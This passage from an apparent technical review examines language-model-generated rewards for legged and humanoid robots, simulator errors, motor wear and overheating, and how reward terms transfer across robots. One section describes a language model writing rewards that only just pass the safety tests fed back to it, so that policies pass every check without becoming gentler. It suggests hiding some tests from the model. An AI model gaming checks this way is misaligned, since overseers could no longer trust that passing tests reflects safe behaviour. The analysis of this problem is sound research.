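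Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students uninvolved in the research two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with the person's comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower. Ma and colleagues also describe its gait as safer and more stable.

Eureka's ranking by forward speed would have put the gait that most people preferred in second place. But the students judged only how a simulated robot looked in one pair of videos. The comments were about running style and did not mention motors, so the preferred gait might still be hard on them. The experiment is evidence that a person can correct visible faults without writing code, though the person has to watch and comment in every round.

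### A language model that ranks motions

*MAPL* gives the judge's role to a language model, GPT-5-mini, and applies its verdicts while the policy is still learning. At intervals the system samples pairs of recorded motions from a simulated Unitree Go2. For each pair it asks the model three separate questions, one about velocity tracking, one about stability and one about smoothness. A smaller network learns from the answers to give each state s a score σ(s). It assumes that the chance of the model preferring motion 1 to motion 0 is

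exp(S₁) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁))

where S is the sum of the scores along a motion. If S₁ is higher than S₀ by 1, the chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the model's answers. The policy's reward is then the change in score from one step to the next:

r = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

A motion that scores well throughout is still the best one under this formula, even though a robot that moves steadily and well would seem to earn nothing. This is because the rewards, summed with a discount factor γ, equal (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores, minus the score at the start.

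Smoothness is the objective most closely related to hardware wear. The system gives GPT-5-mini the total change in joint commands and a measure of stumbling, meaning feet that slip, scrape or skid under strong sideways force. A clear stumble counts for more than a slightly smoother command. The stability question covers body height, bouncing and rocking, so a motion that drags a hip along the floor should lose the comparison. No question covers energy, torque, joint acceleration or joint limits.

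The human-written reward used for comparison has penalties for torque, joint acceleration, joint limits and collisions. *MAPL* reports that its policies matched those trained with the human-written reward on all four terrains (flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles) and beat them on some. But the comparison measured how well the robot followed its commanded velocity, so it doesn't show whether the robot used more torque without those penalties. All the experiments ran in the Isaac Gym simulator.

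Separate questions made the answers more reliable. In a test on 100 pairs, the model's answers to a single overall question agreed with the human-written reward 63 per cent of the time. With a separate prompt and repeated queries for each objective, its answers agreed with the matching part of that reward 88 per cent of the time for velocity, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness. The smoothness figure is unsurprisingly high, since the system had already added up the command changes and the model mostly had to compare two totals. An energy question would probably be just as easy if the system supplied the energy used, but an ordinary program could then compare the two numbers too.

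A person also still decides how much each objective counts. *MAPL* sets the smoothness weight at 0.1 on flat ground and hills and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles, against 1.5 for velocity. Larger smoothness weights gave poor results. Fault reports arrive automatically, but an engineer chooses how strongly the policy responds to those about trembling.

### Faults that the test does not cover

The dragging gait from the DrEureka experiment would pass the base tests in AnyBipe's safety check unless the motors exceeded their torque limits. The robot did not fall in simulation, and a hip on the floor is not a collision between two parts of the robot. The policy might get a warning for tilt or hard contacts, but a policy with warnings can still run on the robot. To block this gait, the check would need to test whether any body part other than a foot touches the ground.

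The best argument for checks is that such a test is easy to add once somebody has seen the fault, and it then applies to every later candidate, whatever reward the language model writes. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) applies expert knowledge in this way to a related problem, where a language model writes the robot's program directly. Its "critics" analyse recordings of the motion for safety and performance problems and offer the user automatic fixes. Their coverage still depends on what the experts thought to include.

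Some faults are also invisible to anyone watching, such as a joint that trembles by a fraction of a millimetre or a motor that slowly overheats. To reduce the need for human attention, Ma and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both suggest replacing the person with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. According to the review of earlier work in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), *HARMON* (2025) already refines humanoid motion by having such a model compare rendered frames with a description, but existing methods lack a principled way to turn this kind of feedback into reward terms. A vision-language model could spot the duck walk and the dragging hip, but detecting heat and small tremors requires sensor data and a numerical test.

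Recent systems still rely on how the behaviour looks. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes RoboForge, which revises a robot's reference motion, its reward or both after seeing how the trained policy performs, with at most three training trials per task. In one case it changed the motion so that the robot folded its legs inward before turning upside down, which kept the robot balanced. Changing the motion is a useful addition because some tasks may have no gentle solution in the form first proposed. But in the comparison on its 19 tasks, human raters scored how well the behaviour matched the request and how well the robot carried it out.

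Feeding failures back can also lead a language model to write rewards that only just satisfy the tests. If a policy failed because its torque passed a threshold, for example, the model can write a reward that keeps the torque just below it. After several rounds, the policies may pass every test without becoming gentler in any other respect. One remedy is to hide some tests from the model. *AURA* (2025), a system that trains a 0.6-metre humanoid, hides its evaluation functions and the disturbances it applies from the language models to imitate deployment in unfamiliar conditions. The same separation would help with motor safety. The model could receive reports from some tests, while the hidden ones determine whether the policy may run.

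Testing also takes computing time, because every candidate needs a trained policy first. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reduces that time with short trial runs. The system diagnoses each failure, has the language model rewrite the reward, and starts full training only when the success rate passes a threshold or the rounds run out. Short trials suit faults that appear early, but a policy that first learns to stay up and only later develops a rough, fast gait could pass.

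### Before and during a run on the robot

Data from the real robot can expose faults that are absent from simulation. *HuGo* (2026) gives an example, although its language model writes the humanoid's control code and not a reward. One policy succeeded in 90 per cent of simulated trials but 20 per cent of trials on the robot. Recordings showed that the robot walked to a button correctly but stopped its hand short. Over three revisions, the success rate rose to 50, 60 and then 90 per cent, with ten trials for each candidate.

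Those revisions required at least 30 more trials on the robot. Tuning by repeated real-world trials is practical mainly when failures do little harm, as when a hand stops short of a button. Collecting data by repeatedly running the Go1 policy that fell on its face at the starting line would have risked damaging the robot, and each failed trial adds wear.

The usual reply is to check in a second simulator first, as AnyBipe does. This filters out gaits that depend on the details of one physics engine, and AnyBipe's base tests would have kept about four in ten of its candidates off a robot. A second simulator does much less to prevent wear, because a policy can pass in both and still ruin a motor if neither models heat. The P1's trouble standing still is a mild example of a fault that appeared only on the real machine.

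A supervisor with a stop button adds some protection during the run. A fall can be over in less than a second, so the supervisor often can't stop the first one and can only prevent another. Overheating is slow but gives no visible sign, and a 30-second test is much too short to produce it.

Recordings from a short test could still warn of overheating. AnyBipe already logs the torques and joint speeds that Ségas and colleagues' temperature prediction needs. If someone has measured a thermal model of the robot, a safety check could run that prediction in the second simulator, and again after a few seconds on the robot, and reject any policy whose predicted temperature is too high. AnyBipe's warning for high total torque is a cruder check, because one knee can overheat while the total stays moderate.

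## Does the fault lie in the reward or in the simulator?

A safety check can reject a bad policy without showing what to change before the next one. The reward may have lacked a term for whatever went wrong, in which case a better reward fixes the problem. Or the simulator may have modeled the floor's friction or the motors' response inaccurately. Even a well-written reward can then lead to a dangerous motion, because the policy has learned to control a simulated robot that behaves differently from the real one.

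The two faults can also make each other worse. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, argue that policies exploit simulator errors, particularly when the reward leaves a lot unspecified. Ibarz and colleagues see no general consensus about which simulator errors matter most. Their experiments with legged robots led them to blame motor dynamics and delays that the simulator left out.

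A rough test is to check where the fault first appears. Without a safety instruction, DrEureka's search produced a dragging gait that was already visible in simulation. The reward did not penalize it, so the reward was at fault. A gait that runs smoothly in simulation but shakes on the robot suggests that the simulator is at fault.

Heat can involve both the reward and the simulator, because a reward can penalize it only if the simulator has a thermal model. The reward in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* uses such a model and penalizes a motor's warming only when it is too fast for the thermal margin the motor has left.

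### How DrEureka finds its ranges

For the running task, DrEureka varies 13 physical parameters one at a time to find the lowest and highest settings at which the first policy, trained without any randomization, still succeeds. It then gives these limits to GPT-4.

The test values come from four general-purpose ranges, such as 0 to 10 for quantities that cannot be negative, so nobody has to know the right scale in advance. The procedure then narrows some of the ranges. The range for joint friction shrinks from 0–10 to 0–0.01, a thousandth of the width. The range for joint damping shrinks from 0–10 to 0–0.5, and the range for the change in gravity along each axis shrinks from ±10 to ±1 metres per second squared.

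The procedure keeps only the two extremes, so it would miss any failures between them. More seriously, it never uses the real robot. It finds the physics under which one policy succeeds in simulation, which may not include the physics of the actual Go1. If the real joints had more friction than 0.01, every policy that DrEureka trained would first encounter that friction on the hardware.

### One reward under different physics

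Ma and colleagues kept the safety-worded reward fixed and changed only the randomization. They then ran the policies on the real Go1's 5-metre track.

| Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choice within the tested ranges (average) | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| The full tested ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
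| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Random choice within the tested ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4's choice with no ranges in the prompt | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
| GPT-4's choice within the original search ranges | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 1.13 |

In each of the last two rows, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many tripped the power-protection fault immediately. Ma and colleagues recorded those runs as 0 m/s and 0 metres. Each average therefore comes from one working policy, which implies that these two policies ran at about 1.4 and 1.3 m/s, roughly as fast as the policies trained on the human-designed ranges.

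These two rows are the strongest evidence against blaming the reward alone. All 32 policies were trained on a reward that multiplies factors for posture, joint limits and smooth commands, and 30 were still unfit to run.

The results don't show that the simulator misdescribed the Go1. The search ranges allow the centre of mass to shift by 10 metres on a robot less than a metre long, and they allow gravity to vanish or double. GPT-4 could choose narrower limits, but the training curves show that the policies had trouble learning in simulation. Many of them had probably never learned to run properly, and a half-trained network can send erratic commands whatever its reward penalizes. If so, testing the policies in the simulator with normal physics would have caught most of the bad ones before they reached the robot. The paper doesn't report such a test.

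The row without randomization is better evidence about the simulator, because the same policy ran 0.49 m/s slower on the robot than in simulation. That loss must come from differences between the simulated Go1 and the real one. GPT-4's randomization ranges raised the average to 1.66 m/s, though the spreads overlap. The dragging policy also trained without randomization, so the reward explains why it fell and the other policy ran, while the simulator's errors slowed the better policy somewhat.

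Ranges drawn at random did worse than no randomization at all. Such a range can easily exclude the real value. Friction between 6 and 9, for example, leaves out every ordinary floor. GPT-4 helped by choosing narrower ranges that still included plausible values.

Ma and colleagues found that policies trained on the full ranges used more hip torque on the real robot than policies trained on GPT-4's narrower ones, which is the result most relevant to wear. They explain that wide ranges, especially for friction, force the robot to over-exert itself.

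Motor strength may contribute too. The full range includes motors at half their normal strength, and a policy that has to run with such motors may learn to send larger commands, which would produce twice the torque in a normal motor. GPT-4's example range goes no lower than 0.75 of normal strength, which would limit the excess torque to about a third.

So the physics settings can affect how hard a robot drives its motors even when the reward is identical. The reward is still partly responsible, because it has no torque term that could have opposed the extra effort. The evidence covers only one kind of joint in runs of a few seconds, and the paper presents it as a histogram without averages.

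### Tuning the ranges on the real robot

If the simulator models the robot inaccurately, trials on the real robot should help correct the simulator. Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with two methods that use real trials to make such corrections.

The cross-entropy method draws several sets of physics values from a probability distribution, trains a policy on each set and runs the policies on the robot. It then shifts the distribution towards the sets whose policies did best. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts real performance from the physics values. It uses the model to choose which values to try next, favouring those with high predicted performance or high uncertainty.

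Each method had 16 tries, as DrEureka did. When the cross-entropy method started from DrEureka's tested ranges, its policy reached 1.46 ± 0.12 m/s and finished the track every time. Bayesian optimization within the same ranges reached 1.28 ± 0.62 m/s. The cross-entropy method failed when it started from the simulator's defaults with a variance of 1 for every value. That spread is far too wide for joint friction, which has workable values only up to 0.01, and rather narrow for ground friction.

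DrEureka took 3 hours, compared with 10 for the cross-entropy method and 20 for Bayesian optimization, mostly because it trains all 16 policies at once. The cross-entropy method trains them in four rounds of four, and Bayesian optimization trains eight together and the other eight one by one.

Tuning with real trials did no better than using ranges chosen entirely from simulation. The simulated Go1 may already have been close enough to the real one, or 16 noisy trials may be too few to tune 13 physical values. These explanations can't be distinguished from the results, which are therefore only weak evidence against the simulator as the main cause. Ma and colleagues also list avoiding tests of unsafe intermediate policies on the robot as an advantage of DrEureka. The advantage is small here, since they also ran all 16 of DrEureka's final policies on the robot.

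### Learning how the motors really behave

Randomization makes a policy tolerate errors in the simulator. Another approach is to reduce those errors, starting with the motors. The PD formula produces its torque instantly, but on a real robot the command passes through layers of software that add delays, then through a motor controller and a joint that can flex.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the formula with an actuator network, a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. They trained it on recordings from the real ANYmal, a quadruped with a spring in each joint, and used it for all twelve joints in simulation. On validation data, its predictions were off by 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for a model that assumes an ideal motor without delays.

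A delay matters for hardware because it can make damping strengthen a vibration instead of reducing it. Suppose a joint vibrates 25 times a second, so that each cycle lasts 40 milliseconds, and the motor responds 20 milliseconds late. The damping term in the PD formula should push against the joint's current motion, but with this delay it pushes against the motion of half a cycle earlier. The joint was moving the opposite way then, so the push now adds to its motion. A policy trained without delays can rely on damping that the real joint doesn't provide, and no smoothness term in the reward would reveal the problem in simulation.

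On the real ANYmal, the average speed of Hwangbo and colleagues' policy was 2.2 per cent off the commanded speed, only 1.1 points worse than in simulation. The policy used 23 to 36 per cent less torque than an earlier hand-designed controller, partly because it walked with straighter knees. The earlier controller was of a completely different kind, so the saving doesn't show how much the actuator network helped, but the close match between simulated and real speed suggests that the corrected simulator was accurate.

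The original method needs torque sensors in the joints, which many robots lack. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) names this as a limitation and notes that the approach has spread only slowly beyond quadrupeds.

Fey and colleagues corrected the simulation of a 6.8 kg arm mounted on a 60 kg quadruped. The arm's joints use harmonic drives, compact gears whose friction and lag make motor current a poor guide to torque. The researchers sent test patterns of torque to the real arm and recorded how the joints moved. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network to add torque in simulation so that the simulated joints moved the same way. In throwing tests with the arm on a fixed base, the simulated and real distances agreed better than with standard methods, and the real throws went farther.

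The corrected simulator didn't remove every hazard. During development, two links of the arm broke and a third bent slightly, because the athletic movements loaded the metal beyond its strength. Fey and colleagues reinforced the arm. They also capped its total power in simulation, which helped keep it out of the manufacturer's power-protection state. An actuator network would not have prevented the broken links, because it corrects how the joints move, and simulated links normally can't bend or break. A more accurate simulator may even let a policy use more of the robot's strength.

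Learned motor models can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and training may steer the robot toward those situations if they yield high reward. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) reports that networks trained only on ordinary walking handle falls and large impacts poorly, and that a model based on the actuator's physics did better. Damaging motions are often unusual, so the errors may be largest for those motions.

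For the yoga-ball task, DrEureka supplements randomization by computing the simulated torques with an actuator network that other researchers had trained on logs from a real robot. Ma and colleagues made no such correction for the running task.

### Predicting the hardware from a simulation

*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) presents PACE, a procedure for fitting a simulator to a particular legged robot. When the researchers replayed the same speed commands in the fitted simulation and on a robot called Tytan, the motion and motor torques matched closely. A simulation without the fitted model had drifted from the real robot after about three seconds.

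In running trials, however, the fitted simulation reached about 4 m/s, while the hardware peaked near 3 m/s because the battery hit its current limit of 32 amperes. A simulator can thus model every joint accurately and still miss a limit that all the joints share. This is a simulator error, and an engineer could correct it by adding the battery to the simulation.

Ségas and colleagues found that an accurate model of the joints didn't prevent overheating. They fitted the simulator to the Go2 with the PACE procedure before training the ordinary walking policy, which still overheated in 19 minutes. A reward that penalized the heat predicted by a thermal model largely solved the problem. That reward didn't need a term for body height, because standing on straighter legs lowers the torque in the calf motors, so the robot learned to stand tall by itself.

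*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboGauge, a test suite for predicting which policies will fail. It takes policies trained in Isaac Gym and runs them in MuJoCo over several terrains, with varied friction, loads, sensor noise and delays. It measures speed errors, motor power, joint-limit violations and how smoothly the torque changes.

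RoboGauge multiplies its measures together, as GPT-4's running reward does with its factors, and then takes a root to get their geometric mean. If seven measures score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, an ordinary average is 0.8, but the geometric mean with equal weights is about 0.68. A fast policy with rough torques is therefore less likely to rank highly than it would be in a ranking by speed alone.

To check the predictions, Wu, Guo and colleagues chose a policy that had trained well but performed much worse on a real Go2, and computed the same measures in both simulators and on the robot. The average error for motor power and joint limits was 0.012 in MuJoCo and 0.033 in Isaac Gym, and for steadiness of motion it was 0.012 and 0.038. The policy's good training results thus came partly from the simulator it had trained in. This is fairly direct evidence that the simulator is a cause, although it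 comes from a single policy.

RoboGauge scored four policies at 0.67, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51. On the real robot, they withstood 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 sudden sideways pulls without falling, which is the same order. On slippery stairs, the second and third policies swapped places. Four policies are too few to establish how well the score predicts hardware behaviour, and none of these tests ran long enough to overheat a motor.

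### An experiment that would separate the causes

Ma and colleagues have already carried out part of the experiment that would settle the matter for the Go1.

| Reward | Good physics ranges | Poor physics ranges | No randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | Ran at 1.66 m/s | 15 of 16 policies dangerous | Ran at 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instruction | Not tested | Not tested | Fell at the start |

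The most informative missing result would come from training with the unsafe reward and good randomization ranges. If the reward is the main cause, the robot should still drag its hip. But randomization might stop the dragging. Higher friction makes it harder to slide along the floor, and GPT-4's friction range went up to 5, so dragging could become too slow to be worthwhile. In that case, the simulated physics would be partly responsible for what looks like a fault in the reward.

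A full experiment would test safe and unsafe rewards under both good and poor ranges. It would need several independent searches for each prompt, since the existing comparison has only one final reward per prompt. Five rewards for each of the two prompts, two sets of ranges and three training runs each would make 60 policies. Both kinds of reward should use the same ranges, because DrEureka derives ranges from a policy and would otherwise train each reward under different physics.

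The robot should log the torque and temperature of all twelve motors, and every power-protection fault. Faults should have their own column, because a score of 0 m/s doesn't distinguish a robot that fell from one whose controller cut the power. Policies that pass a short run would then walk the robot for 20 minutes or more at the same speed with the same load, starting from the same motor temperature. Otherwise a slower policy would look gentler on the hardware because it did less work.

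The simulator should record the same torques. If they are high in simulation, the reward failed to penalize them. If they are low in simulation but high on the robot, the simulator models the motors incorrectly. If they match and the motors still overheat, the reward lacks a penalty for heat. Even a small experiment, with ten policies and a few minutes of walking, could provide this comparison.

The main drawback is wear on the robot, since the poor ranges are likely to produce many policies that trigger the fault. A harness and a short first run would limit the damage.

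Varying only DrEureka's 13 values would still underestimate the simulator's share, because they include motor strength but not delay. Wu, Guo and colleagues randomize delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and Ibarz and colleagues count missing delays among the main causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Repeating each condition with an actuator network in place of the PD formula would show how much of the trembling comes from the motor model.

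## Do the fixes carry over to new tasks and robots?

Ma and colleagues tried DrEureka on three tasks: making the Go1 run, turning a cube in a robot hand, and balancing the Go1 on a yoga ball. They kept the same language model and search settings, but a person wrote a new safety instruction for each task. How much the next engineer can reuse depends on whether most of the protection comes from wording that suits any robot or from details worked out for one task.

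### Three safety instructions

The table separates general wording from task-specific details and lists the terms that limit the motors, their commands or joint range.

| | Running (Go1) | Turning a cube (robot hand) | Balancing on a ball (Go1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | Steady and stable, smooth legs, minimal action rate | Smooth and steady | Safety before performance; penalize jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors |
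| Details for the task | Torso level and near 0.34 m, joints within limits | Cube still in the palm, fingers near their starting position, spin of about 0.25 radians a second | Torso at least one ball diameter above the ground, small penalty weights, torque weight near 0.00001 |
| Motor-related terms in GPT-4's final reward | Change in command, joint limits | None | Change in command, size of command |
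| Motor-related terms in the human-written reward | Torque, joint acceleration, action rate, joint limits | Torque, mechanical work | No such reward existed |

Only the ball instruction mentions motors, and none of GPT-4's three final rewards has a torque or energy term, although both human-written rewards do.

An instruction copied unchanged from one task to another would quickly fail. The yoga ball is 34 inches (0.86 m) across, so a Go1 standing on it can't keep its torso at 0.34 m. GPT-4's running reward includes a height factor of exp(−5 |z − 0.34|), where z is the torso height in metres, so a robot with its torso level with the top of the ball would keep at most 7 per cent of the reward. A torso-height target couldn't apply to the robot hand, which has no torso.

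Words such as "smooth" and "steady" can be reused for new tasks and robots. But on the running task, the posture targets probably did more than the smoothness wording to prevent the dragging gait, so the easiest part of the instruction to reuse may protect the hardware less.

The prompt limits the cube's speed to 0.25 radians a second "for safety", but Ma and colleagues explain that they chose this limit because errors in the simulator produced extreme readings of the cube's spin. The limit guards against a fault in one simulation and is not based on what the finger motors can withstand.

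People also supplied task knowledge when GPT-4 chose the domain randomization. The prompt for the cube gave the real cube's measured mass, 0.046 kg. GPT-4 then randomized the mass between 0.04 and 0.05 kg, although the tested range ran from 0.01 to 1 kg. The prompt for the ball included a warning that the simulator treats the ball as solid and rigid, while the real one is hollow and bouncy.

### The cube reward

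The LEAP hand is a low-cost robot hand with three fingers, a thumb and 16 joints. Its policy receives only the joint angles and their history, so it has to turn the cube without seeing it. GPT-4's final reward at each step is

r = S(ω) − 3 ‖v‖ − 0.2 ‖q − q₀‖ − 5 (only if the cube has fallen)

where ω is the cube's spin about the vertical axis, v its velocity, q the joint angles and q₀ the hand's starting pose. The spin reward S equals ω up to 0.25 radians a second, and above that it is

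S(ω) = 0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω)

A cube turning at 1 radian a second therefore earns 0.78, about three times what it earns at 0.25. Ma and colleagues write that they do not explicitly reward rotation faster than 0.25. Their task score does stop rising at that speed, but GPT-4's reward keeps rising towards 1.25.

The code also has a leftover cap of 2.5 on the spin reward, a value the reward can never reach, and a leftover coefficient of −2.5 for an angular-velocity penalty, which the code never uses. An engineer who skimmed the constants would conclude that GPT-4 had penalized fast spinning.

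The instruction called for smooth motion, but the reward function doesn't take commands or torques as inputs. It may still discourage some jerky motion, because a finger that jerks against the cube throws it about. The penalty for a cube moving at 10 cm a second is 0.3 per step, more than the reward for turning it at 0.25 radians a second. But the function doesn't penalize a finger that trembles in the air, or a hand that squeezes a motionless cube as hard as its motors allow.

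The human-written reward would penalize the squeeze because it subtracts 0.1 × Σ τ² for torque as well as the mechanical work. Neither reward has an action-rate term, so they penalize trembling about equally little.

On the real hand, each trial lasted 20 seconds.

| Configuration | Rotation (radians) | Time before a drop (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
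| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |

The best policy turned the cube about one and a half times, against half a turn for the human design. Ma and colleagues claim nearly 300 per cent more rotation in the paper's introduction, but these figures give 190 per cent. The average policy also turned the cube further than the human design did, but dropped it in some trials. They say the task leaves little room for error, so a policy tends to do either very well or very badly.

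These results show that a reward without motor penalties can produce a policy that works on a real hand for 20 seconds. They don't show how hard the hand worked, because Ma and colleagues don't report its torque. We also don't know how much the safety instruction contributed, because the ablation covered only running.

### The yoga-ball reward

For the ball, GPT-4's final reward is a sum of four terms:

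r = 1.5 × exp((z − 2R) / 7) + 2 × mean exp(−d / 5) − mean |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − 0.3 × mean |aₜ|

Here z is the height of the torso, R the radius of the ball, d the distance from a foot to the top of the ball, and a the policy's output. The height term drops to zero if the torso sinks below the top of the ball.

The divisors 7 and 5 are very large compared with distances of a few tenths of a metre. A foot 30 cm from the top of the ball contributes 0.94 to the average and a foot 10 cm away contributes 0.98, so the balance term barely depends on where the feet are. While the robot stays up, it collects about 3.4 per step, minus the two penalties on its commands. In practice, the robot is rewarded for staying on the ball with small, slowly changing commands.

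A torque weight copied from one reward to another can have a very different effect, because the effect depends on how much torque the motors produce and on the scale of the other reward terms. GPT-4 left torque out of its reward, although the prompt had offered a weight for it, but including it at that weight would have made almost no difference. All twelve motors at 10 N·m give Σ τ² = 1,200, and 0.00001 times that is 0.012, or 0.4 per cent of the robot's reward. The human-written running reward has a torque weight five times smaller, yet the penalty for the same torques equals 12 per cent of the forward-speed reward, because that reward is so small. The human-written cube reward has a torque weight 50,000 times that of the running reward, because finger motors produce much less torque and the rest of that reward is on a larger scale.

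The penalty for abrupt commands was more consistent between the two tasks. If all twelve outputs change by 1 in a step, the running reward falls by 29 per cent and the ball reward by about 30 per cent, even though GPT-4 wrote the rewards in separate searches with different formulas. But Ma and colleagues don't say how an output converts to a joint angle in each task, so a change of 1 might be a larger movement in one than in the other.

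In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 ± 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 ± 5.2 seconds in simulation. The simulated test was harder in some ways, because it included random pushes and a wide range of physics settings. The real robot also wore a strap that a person held level, so it gave no upward support but kept the robot within a metre of the centre.

Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, the robot balanced on the ball for more than four minutes over grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It recovered when people kicked the ball or let air out of it. The project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, has an uncut five-minute video and also shows several falls.

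The five-minute run is by far the longest in the DrEureka experiments, and a policy that shook badly would probably have tripped the power protection well before the end. But it is much shorter than the 19 minutes the loaded Go2 took to overheat. The ball task also had no human-written reward to compare with, and the paper gives no motor readings for it.

### Checking the smoothness term against the training log

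The log that Ma and colleagues print for the ball task covers two rounds of the search. Between those rounds, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5. The log lists the total smoothness penalty and the average episode length, which allow a rough check of whether the commands became smoother. The figures below were calculated from that log and are not results in the paper.

mean change per output = smoothness total / (episode length × weight)

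At the end of training with a weight of 0.1, this gives 72.17 / (237.52 × 0.1), or about 3.0. With a weight of 0.5, it gives 808.17 / (903.98 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The average step-to-step change in each command fell by about 40 per cent.

Even 1.8 would be large, since with the scaling factor of 0.25 used on the Mini Cheetah, it would move every joint's target by 26 degrees at each step. But part of it is probably random noise that the learning algorithm adds for exploration. Both training runs start at about 1.1, and an untrained policy whose commands were mostly this noise would show 1.13 on average, the mean difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Engineers usually switch the noise off on the robot, so the real commands were probably smoother than the logged ones.

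GPT-4 also changed the height term in the same round, so the new weight may not account for all of the improvement. The robot also fell less often in the second run, and a robot that balances well needs fewer violent corrections. Better balance doesn't seem to explain all of the difference, though. When episodes averaged 112 steps in the first run, the mean change was 3.1, compared with 1.3 when they averaged 101 steps in the second run. The two policies were about equally bad at staying up at those points, but the one with the heavier penalty was much smoother.

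The change to the height term probably worked against smoothness, because it roughly doubled the reward for staying up. The penalty for a change of 1 in every output rose from about 6 per cent of the positive reward to about 18 per cent, a threefold increase, while the penalty's weight rose fivefold. In the final reward it is about 30 per cent. This is direct but small evidence that GPT-4 can strengthen a smoothness term over a search.

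It may have kept doing so because smoothness helped the score. The task score on the ball is the number of steps the robot stays up, and it rose from 241 to 925 between the two rounds. On the running task, the dragging gait was faster in simulation than the upright one. Ranking by task score can therefore keep a safety term on one task and remove it on another, depending on whether rough motion makes the robot fail, so success on the ball is weak evidence of how a sprint or a jump will turn out.

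### One reward list for several robots

The question of reuse also applies to rewards written by hand. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card. The policies then ran on both real robots. Rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, but they used fewer than ten, and the set was nearly identical for the two robots.

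Some terms reward following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting the feet to a target height, and staying upright. Others penalize extreme joint positions, crossed or twisted feet, a tilted torso, and abrupt commands. Only the last of these, the action-rate penalty, is aimed at the motors.

Some of the protection comes from outside the list of reward terms. Training ends an episode when any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground. This rule needs no tuning and would have stopped the Go1's dragging gait as soon as its hip touched the ground, but it would also prevent a robot from learning to crawl. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, which helps limit the excessive caution that Ma and colleagues expect added penalties to cause.

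Seo and colleagues also bound each joint's command by the distance from its default position to its limit, so the bound can be calculated for any robot whose joint limits are known. They later found that training was stable without it, and advise removing it if it leaves a robot with too little torque.

This is good evidence that a short list can serve two robots on one task. But both robots are humanoids, and Seo and colleagues used a different reward, taken from earlier work, to train the G1 to copy human motions such as a dance. Their paper lists that reward's terms without their weights, and reports no torque or temperature measurements from the hardware.

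Transfer was harder between less similar robots. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the four-legged ANYmal D to imitate recorded motions of a dog, and two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and the Fourier N1, to imitate recorded motions of people. They list as a limitation that their method needs significant reward tuning from one robot to the next.

The formulas for torque, joint acceleration and action rate are the same on all three robots, but the weights vary widely. The largest tracking weight is 3 on the ANYmal, 10 on the H1 and 30 on the N1. The smallest weight in each list is 0.0000004 on the ANYmal, 0.0000002 on the H1 and 0.00001 on the N1. This is the weight on the joint-acceleration penalty for the ANYmal, and presumably for the humanoids too. Heyrman and colleagues penalized pushing joints past their limits only on the N1.

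So a list of reward terms seems to carry over more easily than its weights, partly because the same torque strains some motors more than others. This happens even within one robot. *Booster Lab* (2026) takes the torque and speed limits for its simulated Booster T1 from measured curves of the real motors, which allow 60 N·m at the knee and 25 N·m at the waist. A load of 25 N·m is therefore 42 per cent of the knee's limit but all of the waist's. The usual squared-torque penalty, which *Booster Lab* also uses, is the same for both joints at that load.

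An engineer could divide each torque by the joint's own limit before squaring it:

−w × Σ (τ / τ_limit)²

At 25 N·m the penalty would then be 1 × w for the waist and 0.17 × w for the knee, and the formula would have the same meaning on a small robot and a large one. The weight w would still depend on the size of the task reward. Measuring how much tuning this saves would require training runs on several robots.

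A similar idea appears in the gait rules of Atasever and colleagues. They set the speeds at which the Barkour robot should change gait from the Froude number,

Fr = v² / (g × h)

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the length of the leg. Values of 0.15 and 0.74 gave changes at about 0.7 and 1.7 m/s for Barkour's 41 cm legs. On a robot with legs twice as long, the same values would give speeds 1.4 times as high. The rule needs one new measurement for each new robot, although Atasever and colleagues have used it only on Barkour.

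### Newer language models and missing motor readings

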